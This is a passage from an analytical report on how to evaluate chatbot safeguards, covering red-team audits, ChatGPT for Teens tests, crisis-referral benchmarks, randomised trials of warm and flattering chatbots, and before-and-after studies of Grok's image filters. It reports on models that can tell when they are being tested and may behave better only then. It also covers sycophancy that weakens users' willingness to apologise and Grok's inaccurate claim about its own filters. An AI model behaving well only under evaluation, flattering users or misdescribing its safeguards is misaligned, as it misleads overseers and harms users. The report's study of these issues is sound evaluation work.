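The large gaps between companies are convincing because the same AI attacker and judge handled every product. The evidence on particular harms is much weaker. On one self-harm goal, Gemini's app gave usable harmful content in two of six attempts, while Claude refused all six. At 95 per cent confidence, six refusals in six attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent.

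The audit simulated a determined user who knew something about overcoming refusals, so 35 per cent is not the share of ordinary Canadians who would receive harmful content. The audit also didn't measure how often the products refused harmless requests. Steel and colleagues left this out deliberately, reasoning that companies already lose customers when a chatbot is too cautious but have no similar incentive to protect users from harm. That is a fair reason to concentrate on harmful answers, but the audit therefore can't show how Meta AI's blunt blocking affects a teenager who mentions self-harm because they want help.

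### Before and after ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute had a rare chance to test safeguards before and after their launch. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology. Its staff ran a set of prompts on teenagers' ChatGPT accounts in July and early August 2026, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of account after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. The two rounds totalled more than 4,000 prompts, some written as if by invented teenagers with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or eating disorders.

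Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. Other results were worse after the launch, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an account from inside the Youth AI Safety Institute. When clinical reviewers thought a prompt needed a crisis resource, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent, and the share that referred the user to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent. By the institute's overall count, ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals after the launch. It also fell short of the institute's 95 per cent standard on three of the five most severe harms.

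OpenAI rejected the findings. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company said its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both sides could be right if more teenagers brought a crisis to ChatGPT in September than in July. ChatGPT could then have displayed more hotlines in total while omitting them from a larger share of the conversations that needed one. OpenAI's monitoring covers far more conversations than the institute could stage, but to settle the dispute the company would have to publish the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared.

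The institute's comparison also does not prove that the new safeguards caused the decline, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. Running the prompts on adult accounts in both rounds would have helped to check this, since a similar fall there would suggest a cause other than the teen mode. The fall from 33 to 23 per cent could also easily be due to chance if each round used 100 prompts, though this would be very unlikely with 1,000.

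The two sides also disagree about the missing alerts to parents. OpenAI said that a link between a parent's and a teenager's account takes several hours to become active and that "the bulk of their testing" may have ended before then, according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, answered in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer and still sent no alerts. Only four alerts arrived in all the tests, all from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. If alerts depend on a user's history, tests on new accounts will underestimate how often they work for long-standing users, but will still show fairly well what happens when a teenager opens an account during a crisis.

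OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised to move users into the teen version automatically if its system estimated that they were under 18. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, hinting that they were 13 and eventually saying so. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that an estimate can take up to two weeks and that users get some weaker protections in the meantime. A one-week test can't refute that, but it shows that a 13-year-old can spend at least a week without the full safeguards.

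ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The institute says it keeps full control over what it publishes. Its verdict of "unacceptable risk" to anyone under 18 gives little sign that the funding made it lenient.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Missed referrals also occur outside teenagers' accounts. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured that gap. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also revised an AI model's draft to set out what a good reply should do. A panel of three AI judges then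 scored 25 models.

The typical model met 71 per cent of the requirements, weighted by importance, and the best met 88 per cent. Models rarely wrote anything harmful, but the typical model met only 46 per cent of the requirements for calming the situation. In 35 per cent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one resource or safety step the clinicians had asked for. Measuring refusals would not have revealed these failures, because nobody in these conversations asked for anything a model should refuse.

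In most of the 35 per cent of cases, the model still pointed the user towards some human help. In 18 per cent of these cases the final reply offered none, and in 5.5 per cent the model had offered none at any stage. These are about 6 and 2 per cent of all the conversations in which models recognised the crisis. Most of the 35 per cent were therefore imperfect referrals rather than missing ones, and the study has no evidence on how much either matters to a person in crisis.

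Rein and colleagues also published 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one model behave badly. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of the 20, most often flattery that kept the user engaged. Because the testers were trying to cause violations, this rate does not show how often long conversations go wrong in ordinary use.

Simulated users who are not trying to defeat the safeguards come closer to ordinary use. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI tested the public versions of six products, including three characters on Character.AI. In 960 conversations of 20 turns, an AI model played six invented people, from a teenage girl to an elderly person, each either thinking about suicide or planning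 it. An AI judge then marked harmful behaviour, such as endorsing hopeless beliefs or discouraging professional care.

The judge model, GPT-5.4, counted an average of 15.1 harmful instances per conversation in companion apps and 5.0 in general chatbots. Among the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4, GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0. The share of conversations counted as harmful depends on the threshold. Nearly half of those with GPT-5.5 and Claude contained at least one harmful instance, whereas between 10 and 23 per cent contained five or more. Six experts had approved the definitions, with a few disputes, but the judge was an OpenAI model and one of the products it assessed was also OpenAI's. A slight bias could not explain the gap between companion apps and the two safest chatbots, but it could affect how those two rank against each other.

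### Retesting after a fix

A retest can support the claim that a fix worked, but the most obvious one, repeating only the attempts that succeeded before, exaggerates the benefit. Suppose that 40 of a red team's 1,000 attempts succeed. The developer retrains the model, the team repeats those 40 attempts, and 8 succeed. The fix seems to have removed 80 per cent of the failures. But a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, and the team picked these attempts because they had worked once. If the team had repeated them on the old model, perhaps only 20 would have worked again, in which case the fix removed 60 per cent.

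The team should therefore test the old and new versions side by side. It can assign testers to the versions at random, as Anthropic did in 2022, without telling them which version they have, and give both groups the same amount of time. Testers should be free to try new approaches, because a developer who trained the model on the 40 known failures may have fixed only those. They should also send harmless requests to check whether the new version simply refuses more requests of every kind. If fewer attacks succeed against the new version, the difference estimates how much the fix reduces harmful output under attack.

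That estimate may not apply outside the test if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Bengio and colleagues say newer models are better at this.

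Suppose a chatbot mishandles 10 per cent of real crises, and retraining makes it more careful only in conversations that look like tests. Its failure rate in testing falls from 10 to 2 per cent, but stays at 10 per cent with real users. The comparison has internal validity, because the retraining caused the drop, but it lacks external validity, because the drop does not extend to real use. Randomly assigning testers does not solve this problem.

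Tests are more reliable when they resemble real use. Testers can use the public product instead of a bare model, write as people in distress really write, and start from conversations that users have donated. They can also include some obviously artificial prompts and see whether the model behaves better on those. The most direct check is to compare the retest with monitoring of real conversations. If failures fall by 80 per cent in the test but by only 10 per cent in real conversations of the same kind, the model may be behaving better because it is being tested, or the test may cover the wrong failures. In either case, the smaller figure is the better guide to what users receive, but outside evaluators seldom have the traffic data to calculate it.

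## Randomised trials with people

Monitoring can confirm that a safeguard has improved the answers real users receive, but not how those answers affect them. The most reliable way to find out is a randomised controlled trial. Investigators randomly assign people to receive the safeguard or not, then compare what happens to the people in each group, or arm.

### Why chance makes a fair comparison

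A companion app might offer a reminder to take a break, which 2,000 of its 10,000 users switch on. Six months later, 30 per cent of those 2,000 say they are lonely, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The reminder may have done no harm, because people who already worry about how long they spend with a chatbot are the most likely to want one. The company could adjust for traits such as age or past use, but only if it had recorded them.

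If the company had assigned the reminder at random instead, both arms would have had roughly the same proportion of worried users, and of people who differ in ways nobody measured, such as shy people and insomniacs. The arm without the reminder would then approximate how the other arm would have fared without it, and the difference between the two arms' average outcomes would estimate the treatment effect.

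Randomly assigned groups can still differ slightly by chance. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, which narrows as the groups get larger.

Random assignment gives a trial its internal validity, but investigators can easily lose it in the analysis. Suppose 40 per cent of the users who get the reminder turn it off. Comparing only those who kept it with the other arm would reintroduce selection bias, because they chose to keep it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations that draws on medicine, economics and psychology, recommends comparing everyone as assigned, whatever they did afterwards. If average daily use falls by three minutes across the whole arm, and the reminder did nothing for those who turned it off, it reduced use among the rest by an average of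 five minutes (3 ÷ 0.6). A company deciding whether to release the reminder needs the three-minute figure, while a designer trying to improve it may care more about the five-minute one.

People leaving a study can also bias the results. If a stricter chatbot drives away its most dependent users, the remaining group will look healthier even though nobody has improved.

### Users, schools, doses and dates

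The simplest trial randomises by user. A provider could switch on a new output classifier for a random half of its accounts. This yields the most information per person, but it works badly when users affect one another. Classmates share accounts and swap tips, so a trial with teenagers might randomise whole schools. That costs precision, because pupils at one school resemble each other. With m pupils per school and a correlation of ρ between schoolmates' outcomes, the trial needs

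1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times as many people. For 200 pupils per school and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 5, so 8,000 pupils tell investigators about as much as 1,600 would if randomised one at a time.

Many safeguards have an adjustable setting, such as a classifier's threshold or the number of minutes before a reminder appears. Investigators can randomly assign participants to three or more arms, each with a different setting. This shows whether more of the safeguard keeps helping, which a two-arm trial cannot show.

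In a staggered release, everyone eventually gets the safeguard, in random order. Each week investigators compare users who have it with users still waiting, so an exam season or a frightening news story affects both groups. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run studies of how AI changes what people can do. One pointed out that companies often release new technology in phases anyway, so co-ordinating with researchers would not cost much. But the comparison ends when the last group receives the safeguard, so this design is poorly suited to harms that take years to appear.

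### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial that randomised how friendly a chatbot was. The trial studied "relationship-seeking" behaviour, in which a chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own and signals that it is invested in the user.

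They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained one further list, v, on thousands of paired answers, one warm and one distant. Training continued until adding v to the model's own numbers made the warm answer more likely and subtracting it made the distant answer more likely. During the trial, one layer of the model passed on

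A + λv

in place of A, its usual numbers, and λ set the dose. The researchers used five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) in Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They could have written the model an instruction to be warm or cold, but in simulations users easily overrode such instructions by asking for a different manner. The same requests hardly moved the steered model, so participants could not talk their way out of their arm.

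The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, and 1,996 of them used the chatbot at least once. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 91 per cent of those who started reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between arms.

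| Outcome | Warm versions (λ above 0) compared with cold ones (λ below 0) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
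| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero |

The appeal of the warm versions faded, with their lead in engagement over the cold ones falling from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session. Sadness at the end of the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose in every arm, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as wanting that outlasts liking, a pattern psychologists know from addiction. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person will come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That estimate has a p-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test, so it is much less certain than the averages in the table.

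Psychosocial health did not benefit. The 95 per cent confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which is consistent with only a tiny average effect over a month. Participants who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. These averages could still hide harm to a few vulnerable people.

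A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot and answered questions again about a month later. One session with a warm version did not measurably change their wish for AI companionship. People who had used the chatbot for a month were twice as likely to say goodbye to it, when offered the chance, as those who had used it once. But people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this difference may come from who took part rather than from the extra weeks of use.

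The trial tested a design setting that a safeguard could change, not a safeguard that any company had deployed. Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of about 0.5 and was lower at 1. A safeguard that turned a gushing chatbot into a merely friendly one could therefore make people more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sits at about 0.28, not far from the peak. Turning the warmth down much further also has a drawback, since 15.8 per cent of the people who said goodbye at the coldest setting felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5 per cent at the other settings.

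Random assignment shows that the steering caused these differences, but it doesn't show that warmth was responsible. Over a slightly wider range of steering doses than the trial used, the model's score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37 to 89 per cent. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore come from sycophancy, and a safeguard that removed the sycophancy but left the warmth might work differently.

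On external validity, *Principles and Guidelines* suggests that investigators state each result with its population, treatment, comparison and period, and leave broader claims to further evidence. Put that way, this trial found that among UK adults recruited online in 2025, four weeks with a warm version of one open model raised separation distress by 6 points compared with a cold version. Because participants earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week, the trial can't show whether warmth makes unpaid users talk for longer, which is how a companion app might cause most of its harm. It also included no one under 18.

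### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, randomly varied how readily a chatbot sided with its user. In their first experiment with people, 804 participants each read about a quarrel and imagined being the person who had posted the story online. Readers of the original posts had judged that person in the wrong. Each participant then read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the readers.

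For the second experiment, the researchers screened 1,713 people and kept 800, mostly by requiring a real conflict from their own lives that closely resembled one of four examples. Each participant discussed their conflict with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as justified in one arm and as unjustified in the other.

| Difference between the flattering and the critical arm, on a seven-point scale | Invented role | Own conflict |
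|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 people. They again found that a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to repair a conflict.

A safeguard against sycophancy would probably achieve less than the table suggests. Cheng and colleagues checked that their flattering model approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so that arm resembles an ordinary product. In the other arm, they instructed the model to disapprove of whatever the user had done, which no sensible safeguard would do. The experiment had no neutral arm, so it can't separate the harm done by flattery from the effect of disapproval. Nobody had judged whether participants were at fault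 in their own conflicts either, so some of those who were less inclined to apologise afterwards may have done nothing wrong.

The outcome is also an intention, recorded minutes after the chat, so it is unknown whether anyone later apologised or whether apologising preserved a friendship.

The most useful result for a company may be that participants preferred the flattering model. In both experiments, they rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. A company that ran an otherwise sound trial but judged success by ratings or return visits would have released the flattering version. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that a one-session test would have overstated how much people go on liking a warm chatbot.

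### When trials find no effect

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, with 981 people. They randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effect of any of these conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but the trial did not randomise how much people used it, and loneliness may have led them to use it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial compared kinds of use and could not show whether chatbots themselves do harm.

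*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a group without a chatbot. It asked 183 participants to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. However, with about 90 people per arm, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.4 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues' interval for emotional health excluded effects an eighth of that size, so their null result is much stronger evidence that any effect is small.

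The choice of comparison matters as much as the size of the trial. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which 296 new university students each spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Without the journal group, researchers could not have told whether the other two groups differed because the chatbot made students lonelier or because texting a fellow student made them less lonely.

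*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which the research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. The experiment's size may explain why it detected an effect that smaller trials missed, though the trials also used different chatbots and comparisons.

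These experiments randomised a chatbot, its manner or the subject of conversation, but none randomised a working safeguard such as a crisis classifier or an alert to parents. Providers may have run such trials on their own users without publishing the results.

### How many people a trial needs

Before a trial starts, investigators decide how small an effect they want to be able to detect. They also choose its power, meaning the chance of detecting that effect if it is real, and a significance level, the chance they will accept of announcing an effect that doesn't exist. By convention these are 80 and 5 per cent. If a share p₁ of people would suffer the outcome without the safeguard and p₂ with it, each arm needs about

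n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If p₁ is 0.15 per cent and a safeguard would cut it by a fifth, to 0.12 per cent, the difference is 0.0003. The formula divides by the square of this difference, 0.00000009, so the trial would need about 235,000 people per arm. Other outcomes need very different numbers of people for the same proportional change.

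| Outcome (invented, except OpenAI's 0.15 per cent) | Without the safeguard | With it | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a friend about the problem | 20 per cent | 24 per cent | about 1,700 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning | 0.15 per cent | 0.12 per cent | about 235,000 |
| Serious injury | 0.02 per cent | 0.016 per cent | about 1.8 million |

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance level of 0.5 per cent for novel claims, because early mistakes in a young field set bad precedents. That would raise the middle figure to about 400,000 per arm, although the guidelines allow a looser standard for very large trials registered in advance. According to the guidelines, detecting a difference in an effect between groups, such as isolated and well-supported users, takes roughly four times as many people as detecting the effect itself.

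For a provider with a billion users, 470,000 people in two arms is less than 0.05 per cent of its customers. Independent researchers run much smaller trials. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, the median sample was 110, and only three exceeded 1,000. With 55 people per arm, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about half a standard deviation. Most of those studies tested whether AI helps people perform tasks, where effects can be that large. A provider would learn almost nothing from a trial of that size about a safeguard against a rare harm.

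*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes testing a protocol on volunteers and concludes that such studies should not aim for statistical power. It argues that researchers should instead describe in detail how people change what they do when they have AI. This makes sense for a few novices in a laboratory, since watching them shows where the AI helped and where it misled them. But description can't show whether a safeguard prevented one in five suicidal crises. Researchers running a large trial can also interview some of the participants, which may explain a result that the averages don't.

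Investigators can also reduce the number of participants they need by recruiting people at high risk. If 10 per cent of participants would otherwise suffer the outcome, detecting a fall to 8 per cent requires about 3,200 people per arm. However, the result then applies only to similar people, and the ethical stakes are higher.

### Outcomes that stand in for harm

The table may lead researchers to measure whether users tell a friend instead of measuring injuries. Medical researchers call such a substitute a surrogate outcome, and they have learned to distrust it. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs, even though the drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats.

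Signs of suicidal planning in a chat log are also a surrogate outcome. If a new safeguard answers every dark remark with the same helpline numbers, users may learn to stop making such remarks. The recorded rate would then fall, say from 0.15 to 0.12 per cent, and the trial would have the power to detect the drop even though users were no safer. A survey asking participants directly about suicidal planning, without using the chatbot, would at least expose that failure.

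A surrogate outcome is reliable when earlier trials have shown that treatments which change it also change the real outcome. Nobody can yet assume this of attachment to chatbots. Kirk and colleagues' warm versions raised attachment on several measures but did not change emotional health within the month. Attachment may cause harm later, only in a few people, or not at all. Following the same participants for a year would help distinguish these possibilities, and any provider that already surveys its users could do it.

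### Models that change and users who talk

Unlike a pill, a chatbot may change during a trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about a model that began refusing far more requests after an update, and researchers could not get the old version back. If an update reaches both arms at the same time, the arms can still be compared, but the result describes a system that changed partway through. If it reaches one arm first, the trial measures the effect of the update along with that of the safeguard. *Principles and Guidelines* tells investigators to fix the model version for the duration of the trial. Kirk and colleagues could do this because they ran an open-weight model themselves. With a commercial model, researchers need the company to keep the version available, and the company may have retired it by the time they publish, leaving them with a finding about a product that no one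 can use.

Participants can also use chatbots outside the trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people with chemical and biological weapons, warns that people in an arm without AI may turn to commercial tools "after hours". Even a web search now exposes them to AI. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues of several defences, including lending out restricted laptops and offering an amnesty at the end, so that people can admit to using AI without penalty. Some practitioners would then exclude those who broke the rules, but this can bias the results, since the people who broke them may be the ones who were struggling most. It is safer to compare everyone by the arm they were assigned to and report how many broke the rules.

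Participants in a safeguard trial who use a rival's chatbot are often not breaching the protocol. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the year before the trial. If a safeguard raises help-seeking by ten percentage points among people who bring a crisis to the chatbot being tested, but three in ten take theirs elsewhere, the effect across the whole arm is seven points. Detecting a seven-point effect takes about twice as many people as detecting a ten-point one. But a provider that wants to know what its safeguard achieves when people can use other chatbots needs the seven-point figure, so investigators should let participants use any chatbot and record which ones they use.

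Interference is harder to repair, because it distorts the comparison itself. Suppose an image generator tests a filter against sexual deepfakes on one of two groups of 10,000 users, each of which would make 100 such pictures a month without it. The filter stops every attempt in the first group, but its members persuade friends in the second group to make 40 of the pictures for them. Investigators count none in the first group and 140 in the second, and credit the filter with preventing 140 pictures when it prevented only 60. Interference can also hide a benefit. If a safeguard nudges lonely teenagers to see their friends, friends in the other group become less lonely too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

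Randomising whole schools keeps most friendships within one arm. It also lets investigators ask every pupil whether anyone has made such a picture of them, which matters because the victims of a deepfake may never have used the tool. However, it reduces precision, as described earlier, and some pupils will still have friends at other schools.

Participants' expectations can also bias the results, because people who know they have a "safer" chatbot may report feeling better for that reason alone. Kirk and colleagues gave every arm a chatbot and varied only its manner, which reduces this problem. A classifier that runs in the background is also easy to conceal, but a break reminder is not. Where participants can't help knowing their arm, researchers can still conceal it from the people who score the interviews or messages.

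### Withholding a safeguard

Leaving some people unprotected so that others can learn from them is unacceptable if investigators already know that a safeguard works. The usual justification for a trial is that they don't know, which is often true of safeguards. For example, a chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide might protect most users but endanger the loneliest users. Releasing it to everybody at once is also an experiment on people, with no comparison group and little chance of noticing the harm.

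A trial is harder to justify when the danger is more obvious. No ethics board should let a model keep giving suicide instructions to half its users when the provider knows how to stop it. In such cases, investigators can give both arms the existing protection and randomise only an addition that may or may not help, such as a follow-up message the next day. They can also compare two promising safeguards with each other, but the trial will then show only which works better, not how much either reduces harm. A staggered release suits a safeguard that the provider can't install everywhere at once, because some users have to wait anyway and drawing lots is a fair way to decide who gets it first.

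Both main experiments took precautions against harming participants. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent, provided a button that ended a session and alerted the researchers, and explained the study's aims at the end. Participants pressed the button only for technical faults. Cheng and colleagues steered people towards fairly minor conflicts and told them afterwards that the model's opinion of them had been part of the design. A trial with people in crisis would need many more precautions, including clinicians on call.

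Requiring consent may skew the sample, because people who agree to join a study of suicidal thoughts may differ from those who would never mention them to a researcher. *Principles and Guidelines* still treats informed consent as essential. It also asks investigators to record harms the same way in every arm, treat uneven dropout as a possible sign of harm, and offer the comparison arm the AI tool after the study. In a safeguard trial, that last step would mean giving the safeguard, if it worked, to the people who went without it.

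Stopping rules limit how long participants go without a safeguard that clearly works, or keep one that does harm. Investigators have to write these rules before the trial begins. If they check the results every week and stop at the first difference that looks significant, they will eventually stop because of a difference that arose by chance.

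## Natural experiments and the problem of displacement

Providers seldom assign safeguards at random. They usually release a safeguard to everyone at once, often during a scandal, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers can still estimate what would have happened without the safeguard if the timing or reach of the release provides a comparison. Such a release is called a natural experiment, and the methods for analysing it are called quasi-experimental designs. Each design relies on an assumption instead of random assignment, and the data can support that assumption but not prove it.

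A trial on one provider's users can also miss displacement, where people blocked by a safeguard continue the same activity elsewhere. Researchers can sometimes use public records of posts, uploads and downloads to follow that activity from one site to another.

### Comparing before with after

In an interrupted time series, researchers measure an outcome at regular intervals, fit a trend to the measurements from before the safeguard, and extend it past the release date to estimate what would have happened without the safeguard. Suppose that reports of sexual deepfakes at a group of schools rise by 10 a month, from 100 in January to 150 in June, and that an image generator adds a filter on 1 July. Extending the trend gives 160 reports for July. If the schools record 130, the estimated effect is 30 fewer reports, whereas simply comparing July with June would give 20.

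This estimate is right only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else affected the reports at the same time. In this example, schools close in July, so pupils have fewer chances to report anything. Data from earlier summers would reveal the mistake. A harder problem arises when companies act because harm has suddenly peaked. Sudden peaks tend to subside anyway, so almost anything a company does then will seem to work.

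### Grok's image editing

Grok's surge in sexualised images was a peak of this kind. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues report that Grok's X account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. X limited the feature to paying users around 8 January. About a week later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

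*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, compares Grok's output on X before and after these changes. Of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire, most of them women. By 13 and 14 January the share had fallen below 10 per cent, which AI Forensics interprets as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards.

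Two measurements are too few for a time series, and several things could explain the drop between them. The paywall changed who was requesting images, since verified users had made 22 per cent of them before it and virtually all of them afterwards. The craze may also have been fading. X announced its block only on 14 or 15 January, after the share had already dropped, so either the company had switched the filter on earlier or the filter was not the main cause. Daily figures for paying users alone would help to separate these explanations. A sudden fall among them on the day the filter started would suggest that the filter caused it.

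The harm depends on the total number of images as well as the share that show people in minimal attire. If Grok had gone on making images at the rate of early January, a share of 10 per cent would have meant about 440,000 such pictures in nine days. At the earlier, much lower rate, a share of 53 per cent would have meant about 165,000. The share could therefore have fallen by four fifths while the number of such pictures more than doubled. Conger and colleagues report that the paywall greatly reduced the number of images, so both the share and the number of such pictures probably fell on X. However, their count stops on 8 January, so it does not show how far the total fell. A count of all images would also mislead, because a paywall stops people from making harmless ones too.

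Estimates of harm also depend on how it is defined. For overlapping periods, Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of Grok's images were sexualised pictures of women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 65 per cent also included men and children. After X announced its block, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block appears less successful if those pictures count as failures.

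X's restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website. On 19 January, after the new block, AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok, according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. The overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, and this material was far more explicit than the pictures on X. When Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image the next day, it received a refusal and a claim that nobody could reliably make such pictures with Grok any more. One refusal, or a chatbot's description of its own filters, is weak evidence that the filters work.

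The explicit material shows that the safeguard had a gap, but not that users had moved from X to the website. The site had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since August 2025, and journalists reported pornographic output there on 7 January, before X imposed either limit. A rise in sexual requests on the website just as X tightened its rules would be evidence of displacement. A move to the website might also change the harm each picture does. On X, 95 per cent of posts mentioning Grok's account were replies to somebody else's post, so the woman in the photograph and her followers could easily see the result. A picture made in private may never reach her, but if it does, it may be much more explicit.

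By mid-January French prosecutors, Ofcom (Britain's communications regulator) and California's attorney general had opened investigations. The European Commission had ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Those documents might show when each filter started, how many requests it blocked and what the blocked users did next, none of which outsiders can learn by sampling public posts. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether on 12 January, so researchers with data by country could compare them with countries that did not.

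### Adding a comparison group

Difference-in-differences is a method for making such a comparison. Researchers measure how much the outcome changed where the safeguard arrived, then subtract the change over the same period where it did not:

Effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁).

T is the outcome in the treated group and C is the outcome in the comparison group. The number 1 marks the period before the safeguard and 2 the period after. In an invented example, an image generator adds a filter in Canada in March and in Australia in the summer. Police in the two countries receive the following numbers of reports of sexual deepfakes.

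| | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (filter from March) | 500 | 400 | −100 |
| Australia (no filter yet) | 300 | 360 | +60 |

The estimated effect is −100 − 60 = −160 reports a month. Comparing April with February in Canada alone would have shown a fall of only 100. Comparing the two countries in April would have made the filter look harmful, because Canada still had more reports.

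The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that Canada's reports would also have risen by 60 without the filter. Researchers usually check whether reports in the two countries moved together in earlier months. Similar earlier trends support the assumption, but they can't rule out the effect of a Canadian police campaign that began in March. Researchers also have to decide whether to assume equal changes in numbers or in percentages. Australia's increase of 60 reports was a 20 per cent rise. The same percentage rise in Canada would have been 100 reports, making the estimated effect −200. Choosing the measure before seeing the results prevents researchers from picking the more flattering answer.

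As in a randomised trial, displacement into the comparison group makes the safeguard look more effective than it is. If 40 of Australia's 60 extra reports concern pictures that Canadians made through Australian accounts, reports would have risen by only 20 in each country without the filter. The true net reduction is 80, half of what the formula gives.

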